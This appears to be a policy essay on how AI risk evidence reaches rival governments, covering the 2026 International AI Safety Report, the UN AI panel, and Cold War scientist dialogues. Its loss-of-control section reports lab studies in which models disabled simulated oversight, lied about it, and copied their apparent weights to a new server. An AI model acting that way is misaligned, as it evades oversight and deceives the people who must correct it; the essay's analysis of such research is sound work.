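Loss of control divides experts more than almost any other subject in the 2026 edition. The term means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring it would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues state that opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly", without choosing a side or looking for a midpoint. They trace the disagreement to what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them.

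They then divide the scenario into conditions that would all have to hold, and go through the evidence for each:

| Condition | What the evidence showed by the end of 2025 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| A system is able to undermine human control | Models showed some of the abilities in laboratories, but usually failed in basic ways or were caught | Whether and when systems will combine these abilities reliably in the real world |
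| It has a tendency to do so | Models sometimes acted against the intentions of developers and users | Whether this foreshadows worse behaviour, and whether current training methods can correct it |
| People give it the opportunity | Competition and cost can push companies to spend less on safeguards | How much access and authority people will give to AI systems |

The laboratory evidence is easy to overstate. In one study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements about what they had done when researchers confronted them. In the same study, a model copied files to a new server after researchers presented them as its own code and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A sceptic can reply that the instruction invited the misconduct and that the setting was artificial. The writers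 call such cases relatively simple examples, and add that models of the time could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves outside the laboratory, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power.

The choice of definitions also helps people with different views accept the same finding. The writers define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. They add in a note that their definitions refer only to a system's outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about whether the system is conscious. Researchers can therefore agree on what happened in the experiment even if they disagree about whether AI models have something like intentions.

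These methods allowed people who disagree about extinction to agree that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, that the relevant abilities were improving, and that testing for them was getting harder. But the chapter gives no probability for loss of control and does not use a fixed scale of confidence like the IPCC's. Readers learn that "some experts" find loss of control plausible, but not whether this means one in twenty or half of them. In the first section's terms, the chapter makes the possible causes of the danger more legible than its size.

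### Where forecasts come in

Bengio and colleagues do give numbers for narrower questions, mostly about how fast AI will improve. In one study they use, experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would answer 75 percent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would speed up enough to fit six years of progress into two. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20 percent. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8 percent, but raised this to 18 percent if AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. The conditional estimate is useful because it identifies an event that would change the sceptics' minds.

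For the longer view, the report draws on four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In the first, progress stalls, and AI quickly does tasks that take people hours but remains unreliable. In the second, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at mental work in general. The OECD considers all four plausible and does not say which is most likely.

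A government can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in each of them. They are less useful for deciding how much to spend on a danger that arises mainly in the fourth. Governments can also read them selectively. One that wants to race ahead can cite the scenarios to justify planning for the second, while its rival cites the same page to justify preparing for the fourth.

### What the UN added

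The UN General Assembly created its panel in 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments discuss the panel's findings. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the resolution passed by consensus. The Assembly then appointed 40 experts, including two from the United States and two from China. They serve three-year terms and speak for themselves rather than their governments. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

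The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, over more than 60 online meetings and one three-day in-person meeting. It had to finish before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The members declare a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. This standard is much easier to meet than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, and it helps explain how 40 people from very different fields could finish so quickly.

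The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. One argument for such a rule is that when a document combines evidence with a policy recommendation, people who oppose the policy will look for faults in the evidence. The panel does not always keep to its mandate. It writes that AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, are a change that "demands action". It also calls a UN platform for talks between companies, governments and scientists a promising option. An American official who distrusts the UN could reasonably read that as a recommendation.

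The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, so the members left out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse that concerned the military. American and Soviet leaders learned about nuclear danger largely by studying weapons, but the UN panel cannot examine the systems that the American and Chinese armed forces may fear most in each other's hands.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses firmer language about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. The panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The passage does not mention the experts who think the scenario implausible. In describing the evidence dilemma, the panel also stresses that evidence may arrive too late and says less about the harm of acting too early. The difference may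 reflect six more months of progress in AI, the shorter format, or the views of the people who drafted these passages.

Officials should be careful about counting the two reports as independent confirmation of each other. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Report, and the panel cites that Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma. The UN's endorsement shows that a broader group of experts was willing to accept these points, which matters politically, but the two reports rely on much of the same evidence.

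### Is the UN panel independent?

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique on the website Tech Policy Press. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) complains that readers cannot check whether the panel serves anyone's interests, though it does not accuse the panel of doing so. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder) but not the amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. It also doesn't explain how it chose its topics or what it does when members disagree.

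Tucker and colleagues also argue that the panel hides disagreement by presenting a "smoothed" consensus, although its mandate is to document where scientists differ as well as where they agree. This criticism fits the passage on loss of control better than the economic chapter, where the panel sets out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explains which assumptions separate them. The members seem to have found it easier to show a dispute among economists than one within their own field.

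They also object that the panel relies on evidence from AI developers or groups close to them, even though it warns that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. The objection is fair for results that companies report about themselves. It is weaker for one example the critique gives, the estimate of how fast AI agents are improving, because that comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Leaving out company evidence altogether would be worse, since only the companies have seen inside most frontier models. The panel could instead mark which claims come from developers, as the International AI Safety Report does with asterisks on some of its references.

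It is harder to judge whether governments influence the panel. Tucker and colleagues point out that states appointed the members and set the calendar, and that the secretariat sits inside a UN office with its own policy agenda. The panel states that it had full discretion over the content, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. But that promise doesn't replace formal procedures, and the critics want the panel to publish its methods and its replies to reviewers, adopt a fixed scale for stating confidence, and set up a conflict-of-interest committee. The IPCC already does most of this.

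Two other Tech Policy Press articles criticize the panel on different grounds. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* faults the panel for describing how few firms control AI without proposing to redistribute that control. The panel's mandate rules out such proposals, so this is really an objection to the mandate. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* argues that the panel writes about AI models as if they operated independently of the companies that make them. This criticism is partly fair, although the panel does mention the "decisive role" of developers in safety decisions. It matters for making AI danger legible, because people who blame "the AI" for a harmful act see a different cause from people who blame its maker.

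The UN could also have had a second body review the report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a committee of experts draft the annual report and that a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Footnotes could have recorded objections without changing the scientists' wording. But the review would have taken time and might have exposed the scientists to more of the political pressure that worries the critics in Umeå.

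### Who stands behind the findings

The United States withheld its backing from both efforts in 2026. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had named the Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that the American government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The government did not explain whether it objected to the content or was retreating from international agreements, as it did in January when it left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

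China nominated an expert to the Report's advisory panel, but this was less than an endorsement. The nominees only gave technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Britain and India showed a little more support, with a minister from each writing a foreword.

The United States publicly objected to the UN panel in February 2026, when it requested a recorded vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 experts. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*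 (2026) lists China, Russia and America's European allies among the supporters.

In the speeches, the American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the means to develop and use AI, as a "core issue". Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank, not to the panel itself.

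The votes are therefore weak evidence of how either superpower sees the danger. The Americans objected to the UN's authority rather than to any finding, so Chinese officials cannot conclude that Washington thinks AI is safe. Nor can American officials conclude that Beijing fears loss of control, because China had other reasons to support a UN body in which developing countries have a large say. It is an achievement that Bengio's two groups have produced findings that American and Chinese scientists share, but they have not created common knowledge between the two governments.

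UN News (2026) quoted the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as saying at the launch in July, "We can no longer say we did not know." He was right that no government can now claim not to know the main arguments. But a government can receive a report without believing it, and its rival will find it hard to tell whether it does.

### Where the findings have gone

The clearest use of the two reports so far is in diplomacy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) says the UN panel's findings informed the July meeting in Geneva, to which the UN invited all its members. The panel's next annual report will go to the second meeting, in New York in May 2027. The findings have also reached Chinese readers. The state-owned newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 Report and quoted its chair and one of its lead writers, and Fudan University's *First Report of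 the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) appeared within a week of the panel's launch.

Influence on law is much harder to establish, because a rule can resemble a report without deriving from it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The International AI Safety Report describes such frameworks at length, but some companies had published them before its first edition. Some Chinese rules and the Report both address models that deceive people or copy themselves. Scientists in China and the United States had discussed these dangers before the Report, so the overlap could come from a common source. Showing influence would require a citation, a drafting record or testimony from someone who worked on the rule.

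### How quickly a finding goes out of date

A government that accepts a finding still has to check how old it is. METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes to do them. Bengio and colleagues used an estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. The UN panel gave a range of four to seven months, and its chart shows a doubling time of 4.6 months since October 2024.

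Something that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. A year after a measurement, a doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. A doubling time of four months gives 2^(12/4), which is 8. The same formula shows how far other findings would fall behind:

| Age of the finding | Too low by a factor of, if length doubles every 7 months | Too low by a factor of, if it doubles every 4 months |
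|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 |
| 2 years | 11 | 64 |
| 5 years | 380 | 33,000 |

The 2026 Report drew on evidence from before December 2025 and came out two months later, so by this measure it was already somewhat out of date when it appeared. It stated that AI agents could complete tasks of about 30 minutes with 80 percent reliability. A year after that measurement, a reader should have expected agents to complete tasks of between 1 hour 40 minutes and 4 hours. An assessment that took five years, like the IPCC's, would be useless for this purpose.

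The calculation assumes that the trend holds, and it applies to well-specified software tasks, which are less messy than most real work. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Some findings will stay valid much longer than others. The three conditions for loss of control will probably still be the right things to examine in several years. Statements that AI cannot yet do something are likely to reassure officials most, but they may be out of date within months.

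Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report said that experts gave even odds that AI would reach 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported a best score of 88 percent, though possibly on a somewhat different set of problems. An official who had used the forecast to judge how much time was left would have been wrong by about four years.

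## What do dialogues between scientists of rival countries achieve?

Officials often receive scientific reports without anybody they know to vouch for them. The organisers of scientist dialogues hope the participants can do this. Scientists from rival countries meet, try to agree on what is dangerous and why, and then go home to persuade their own governments. American and Soviet scientists held such talks about nuclear weapons from 1957, and Western and Chinese scientists have held them about AI since 2023.

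### How the talks are supposed to work

Officials who don't understand a technical problem may not know what their country's interest in it is. Haas (1992) argues in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on epistemic communities, that officials who cannot estimate a policy's consequences turn to experts, who explain what causes the problem and what each policy would do about it. The officials then work out what their country should want. If the experts advising two governments share an explanation, the governments may arrive at compatible policies without either persuading the other. The effect lasts longest when the experts take up posts in ministries and international bodies.

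Haas required the members of such a community to share values and a practical aim, as well as beliefs about causes and evidence. He thought experts could explain how a physical or social process works, but that this was different from guessing what a rival intends. For example, a physicist can tell a minister what a bomb does to a city, but not whether the other side will keep its promises. Haas added that the distribution of power still constrains what states do with expert advice. A study in the same issue of the economists who planned the postwar economic order found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. AI is a hard case for the theory because it is at the centre of the rivalry between the United States and China.

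### Pugwash and the test ban

Twenty-two people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. The meeting was a response to a manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had asked scientists to assess the danger of nuclear weapons together. The Pugwash conferences became a regular event. Participants spoke for themselves, although the Soviet authorities decided which Soviet scientists could go.

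A nuclear test ban was an obvious subject for scientists to discuss because its main obstacle looked technical. Each side wanted to know whether it could catch the other testing underground, where an explosion can resemble an earthquake. In 1958 the governments sent experts to Geneva to find out. Within two months, the experts agreed that a network of roughly 170 land stations and some ships could identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons.

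The agreement soon broke down. New American tests suggested that earthquakes would be harder to tell from explosions than the experts had thought, and an American physicist calculated that a bomb set off in a large cavity would shake the ground far less. Soviet officials, who had accepted the Geneva figures, suspected that the new findings were a pretext. Scientists routinely revise their estimates, but a rival government that has just accepted an estimate may see the revision as a trick.

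In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Three months later, Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three of these "black boxes", with two or three inspections a year. He believed American contacts had told Soviet officials that this would be enough. The Americans denied it and wanted at least eight inspections. Informal contact had brought the idea to Khrushchev within months, but it had probably also given him a false impression of the American position. The 1963 test ban treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

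Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influence on that treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several others. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked for firmer evidence in Soviet archives and interviews for *Unarmed Forces* (1999). He found that Soviet reformers did use their Western colleagues' arguments at home. How far those arguments got depended on the political system. Few people could reach a Soviet leader, but an idea that reached one could become policy quickly. American scientists could talk to many officials and members of Congress, but any of them might block a proposal.

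### Persuading Moscow that a shield was dangerous

Scientists had a harder argument to make about missile defence. In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot down incoming warheads. American arms control specialists argued that these systems could leave both sides less safe. If one country could stop most of the other's missiles, the other would build more, and in a crisis each might fear losing its ability to strike back if it waited. Many people found this argument perverse. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that defence was moral and offence immoral.

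Five years later the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited ABM systems. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traced the treaty's central idea to a network of American scientists and strategists. In his account, they developed the idea in the United States, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, and Murray Gell-Mann, a physicist, argued against missile defence at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964. A smaller Soviet–American group, named after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965.

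Adler describes one group in the American network that blamed international conflict on clashing national interests and another that blamed the weapons themselves. They could work together because both wanted arms control in the short term. The achievements he credits to the network go well beyond warning people about a danger. They include technical knowledge, a coherent agenda for negotiation, methods of verification and help in persuading Congress.

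The timing suggests that the scientists did not persuade Moscow by themselves. The Soviet army paraded what looked like a new ABM missile in November 1964, about nine months after the Udaipur meeting. An observer cited by Adler says that Soviet interest in Western ideas of arms control had begun to grow after the Cuban missile crisis. Adler also writes that Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, since they thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted recognition as equals, and hoped to save money. These motives explain why they wanted to slow the arms race, but it was from the scientists' theory that they learned why limits on *defences* would help and why an American who proposed such limits might be sincere.

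Expert opinion did not settle the matter in Washington either. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, complained that about nine-tenths of the scientists who normally spoke publicly on defence opposed it, but in 1969 the Senate narrowly let the programme go ahead.

### Listening for explosions

Over decades of argument about underground tests, seismologists gradually removed much of the doubt. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Governments appointed its members, so it was not a Track 2 dialogue, but its task was strictly technical. The members could work out what a network would detect and leave diplomats to decide whether that was good enough for a treaty.

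The group kept meeting for twenty years, including the early 1980s, when relations between the superpowers were very bad. It ran large international trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which countries at first mostly exchanged measurements taken from their records and later shared the recorded waves as well. When governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban in the mid-1990s, they based its monitoring system largely on this work. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network is operating and detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

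Seismologists also helped assess whether the Soviet Union was complying with a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration accused it of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists replied that the government was misreading the signals. The hot rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. The CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet yields in 1986. That summer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, set up seismometers near the Soviet site by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site.

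Although Haas's experts could not say what a rival intended, these seismologists could help show what it had done, because they had a physical signal that crossed borders without governments' consent. Training a dangerous AI model produces no such signal that distant instruments could detect.

### A disaster that existed only in models

Nuclear winter is the closest Cold War parallel to the gravest AI risks because nobody had ever seen a nuclear winter. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations of how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, smoke from burning cities blocked so much sunlight that inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C within weeks. People in the country that struck first might therefore freeze and starve even if nobody struck back.

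Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply warmth. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy's computing centre, used a three-dimensional model and also found severe cooling. American and Soviet scientists discussed the danger publicly over a satellite link in November 1983. But the Soviet result was weaker confirmation than it looked, because the grid was very coarse, Aleksandrov had adapted the model from an American one, and the calculation relied on American assumptions about the smoke.

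In 1985, an international review by about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries followed. It focused less on a single temperature and more on food, and concluded that failed harvests could kill more people than the explosions. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a better model gave an average summer cooling of about 12°C over northern land, roughly a third of the original figure. Turco, Sagan and their colleagues lowered their own estimates in 1990. Since 2007, researchers using modern climate models have found that the cooling could last for years, while others dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Estimates of the size of the effect have risen and fallen over four decades, but the basic mechanism and the danger to harvests are still supported.

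Leaders on both sides took notice. Reagan told the New York Times in February 1985 that reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war might have no victor, because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He mentioned the failed summer that followed a 19th-century volcanic eruption. Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that the American and Russian models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

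It is hard to know how much weight to give these remarks. Gorbachev spoke many years after the event, and he had strong economic reasons to end the arms race. A month after Reagan's interview, the Pentagon told Congress that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and for his missile defence programme. It regarded Soviet interest in the subject largely as propaganda. Nuclear winter therefore did well on three of the four tests in the first section, at least among scientists, who believed in the danger, agreed that smoke would cause it, and said so in front of each other. But officials could accept all of this without changing their policy.

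### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The organisers of the AI talks had the Cold War in mind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University began the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* describes the first four meetings. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the institute that Zhang founded, gives the text agreed at the fifth.

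| Meeting | Some of those who signed | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founders; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Max Tegmark of MIT | Coordinated research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks from frontier AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | The founders; Geoffrey Hinton; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI | Red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
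| Venice, September 2024 | The founders; Hinton; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu AI | Emergency agreements between countries; proof of safety from developers; research on how to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | The founders; Hinton; Fu Ying; two staff members of a Chinese government research academy | Tests before and after release; red lines that others can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
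| London, April 2026 | The founders, with other scientists and governance experts | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks by people using AI |

The Shanghai statement asserted that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' safety efforts. The International AI Safety Report attached more caveats to similar evidence six months later. A group trying to persuade officials in a page or two has less room for caveats, but sceptics can fairly complain that the statement had fewer.

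In London the scientists discussed a more immediate danger, predicting that within a year criminals and other private attackers with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other essential systems, build their own capacity to test models, and set thresholds above which a developer must test a model and perhaps delay its release. They wanted a legal agreement on this because voluntary promises would not be enough. On biology, they asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and for developers of openly released models to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data.

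The statement says the United States and China have a particular responsibility. Its choice of threat probably makes cooperation easier, because while Washington and Beijing may suspect each other of wanting better cyberweapons, neither wants a criminal gang to have them. It mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the later dangers for which the cyber problem should serve as a warning. The prediction also has a date, so officials can check it.

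Scientists have also tried to agree on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) came out of a meeting that brought together researchers from Chinese and American universities and companies. It built on the International AI Safety Report and listed research that people with different views could agree was valuable, in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, July 2026) added to the list, with sections on the risk of losing control and on secure facilities for testing models.

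A research agenda requires less of governments than a red line does. Two scientists can agree that somebody should study how to detect deception in AI models even if they disagree about whether a deceptive model could ever escape. The seismic experts in Geneva made progress similarly, by working on detection and leaving the treaty to others. But they had one well-defined task, while the Singapore list covers a whole field and nobody has to carry out any of it.

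### China's AI safety association

After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, several of China's leading AI thinkers began to want a Chinese counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the effort through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Tegmark raised the subject of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute.

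The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Yao, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, are closely involved. All three had already signed IDAIS statements. The association's Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

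Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty, but they note that it does little within China. As of mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear. The researchers think the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions, and that economic growth remained the government's priority.

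### The same few people

Critics can easily point out that many of the same people sign the dialogues' statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories to the Shanghai statement, 21 of whom had signed at least one of the three earlier statements. Some repetition is useful, since people speak more frankly to those they know, and the Doty group met for a decade for much the same reason. The greater weakness is that most participants were already worried when they arrived. Wen Gao, a computer scientist who had briefed the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo on AI, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that human-level AI was a distant possibility. He signed none of the first four statements. Agreement among people who were already worried shows that the concern exists in both China and the United States, but not how common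 it is in either country.

American officials may also wonder whether the Chinese participants say what they believe or what their government wants foreigners to hear. Fu Ying spent her career in diplomacy, and Chinese university presidents are generally party officials. Yao, at least, says much the same to Chinese audiences as to foreign ones. He warned the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and would be eliminated if they did nothing. An independent Chinese scientist would be easier to believe, but would probably have less access to the leadership. Western scientists had the same difficulty with their Soviet colleagues, who were useful partly because they were close to the state.

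Chinese scientists seem to have access to senior officials. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, argues that senior academics have more say in AI policy in China than in the US, because they fill the advisory bodies while company executives keep a lower profile. IDAIS reports that participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms that the city's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts during the 2025 dialogue, though it reports that Chen talked mainly about AI as a priority for Shanghai's development. The organisers describe no comparable meeting in Washington. If dialogues influence governments through scientists those governments trust, they seem likely to have less influence on the American government.

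### Have ideas moved into policy?

None of the statements is binding. Pugwash statements weren't either, so it is more useful to ask whether governments later adopted the ideas. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, states that such dialogues have informed official negotiations, but the order of events supports a weaker claim.

Several of the ideas were in Chinese policy before the dialogues took them up. In 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to stay under human control. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023, about two weeks before the first IDAIS meeting. At the end of February 2024, China published a technical standard that warns of models copying themselves and deceiving people, days before the scientists in Beijing drew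 red lines against the same behaviour. In these cases Chinese scientists and officials already knew the ideas from the wider research literature or from each other. This fits Haas's theory of a community of experts, but little of the credit belongs to any particular meeting.

The dialogues could more plausibly have influenced later events. The head of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments that AI developers made in Seoul. In July the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered disasters and biological threats. Sheehan considers this potentially important but ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and an official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms rather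 than AI escaping human control. He also offers another explanation for some of China's cooperation. Chinese officials have often worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing the Bletchley Declaration helped them keep a place in it.

By July 2026, China's top leadership was speaking more explicitly about the dangers of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as telling the World AI Conference that countries must refine measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the race to superhuman AI, collected such statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it left out evidence to the contrary. Still, a leader's public speech commits him more than an adviser's signature does, and the American government can hear it, which brings it closer to common knowledge than anything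 the scientists could produce among themselves.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, an issue that unofficial talks had also covered. By then, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua had spent years discussing AI and national security with American think tanks, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features an American who had taken part in a dialogue on the subject for seven years. The talks may have made the agreement easier to reach, but neither leader needed a scientist to explain the danger.

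The American government has moved less towards the scientists' view. Brookings reports that the American speaker at the UN's meeting on AI governance in July 2026, a White House adviser, stressed adoption and economic growth. In the consultations before that meeting, most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments ranked help with building AI capacity first. But *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September American and Chinese officials discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. The scientists in Venice had asked for emergency agreements between countries two years earlier, though by the time of these talks both governments had also seen what the newest models could do to computer networks.

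## What is a capability demonstration, and what makes one convincing?

Officials may find a danger easier to believe when they see it than when scientists vouch for it. Capability demonstrations, whether live or in a published test, are based on this idea. There are two precedents involving the atomic bomb. Scientists proposed a demonstration of it in 1945, and the US government let foreign observers watch two nuclear tests in 1946.

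### A bomb on a barren island

Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory feared that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would lose the United States the trust it needed to negotiate controls on nuclear weapons. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed instead to explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The scientists wanted to show both that the bomb worked and that the United States could refrain from using it in war. The report left open a later attack on Japan if the other nations and the American public approved.

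The scientists also saw a danger in any demonstration. Without an agreement, they expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". If the government thought an agreement was impossible, the scientists preferred to wait and leave other countries unsure whether such a bomb could work.

James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, according to the Nuclear Museum. Four days later, four senior physicists who advised the government rejected its main proposal. They wrote in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They stressed their duty to help save American lives. They also leaned towards the view of colleagues who thought that using the bomb would improve international relations, and who cared more about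 preventing war than about abolishing one weapon. But they wanted the United States to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Arthur Compton added in a 1956 memoir that announcing a demonstration that then failed would have been worse than holding none. The Interim Committee, which advised on how to use the bomb, sided with the four physicists on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

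Franck and his colleagues wanted to persuade the governments that would have to agree on controls after the war, while the advisers were thinking of Japanese leaders who had to decide whether to surrender. An explosion on an empty island might have persuaded those governments but not the Japanese leaders.

### The shrug at Bikini

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among more than 90 target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. To support its claim that the tests were defensive, the government invited journalists and two observers from each of the other eleven countries on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the first test disappointed the press. The bomb missed its target by several thousand feet and sank only five ships. Reporters watched from 20 miles away, too far to feel the shock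 wave, and treated the bomb as almost a dud. The media generally concluded, according to the history *Operation Crossroads*, that the atomic bomb was "just another weapon".

TIME magazine reported that Simon Alexandrov, one of the Soviet observers, pointed to the cloud, shrugged and said, "Not so much." He told an American scientist that the test was supposed to frighten the Soviets but that they were not afraid.

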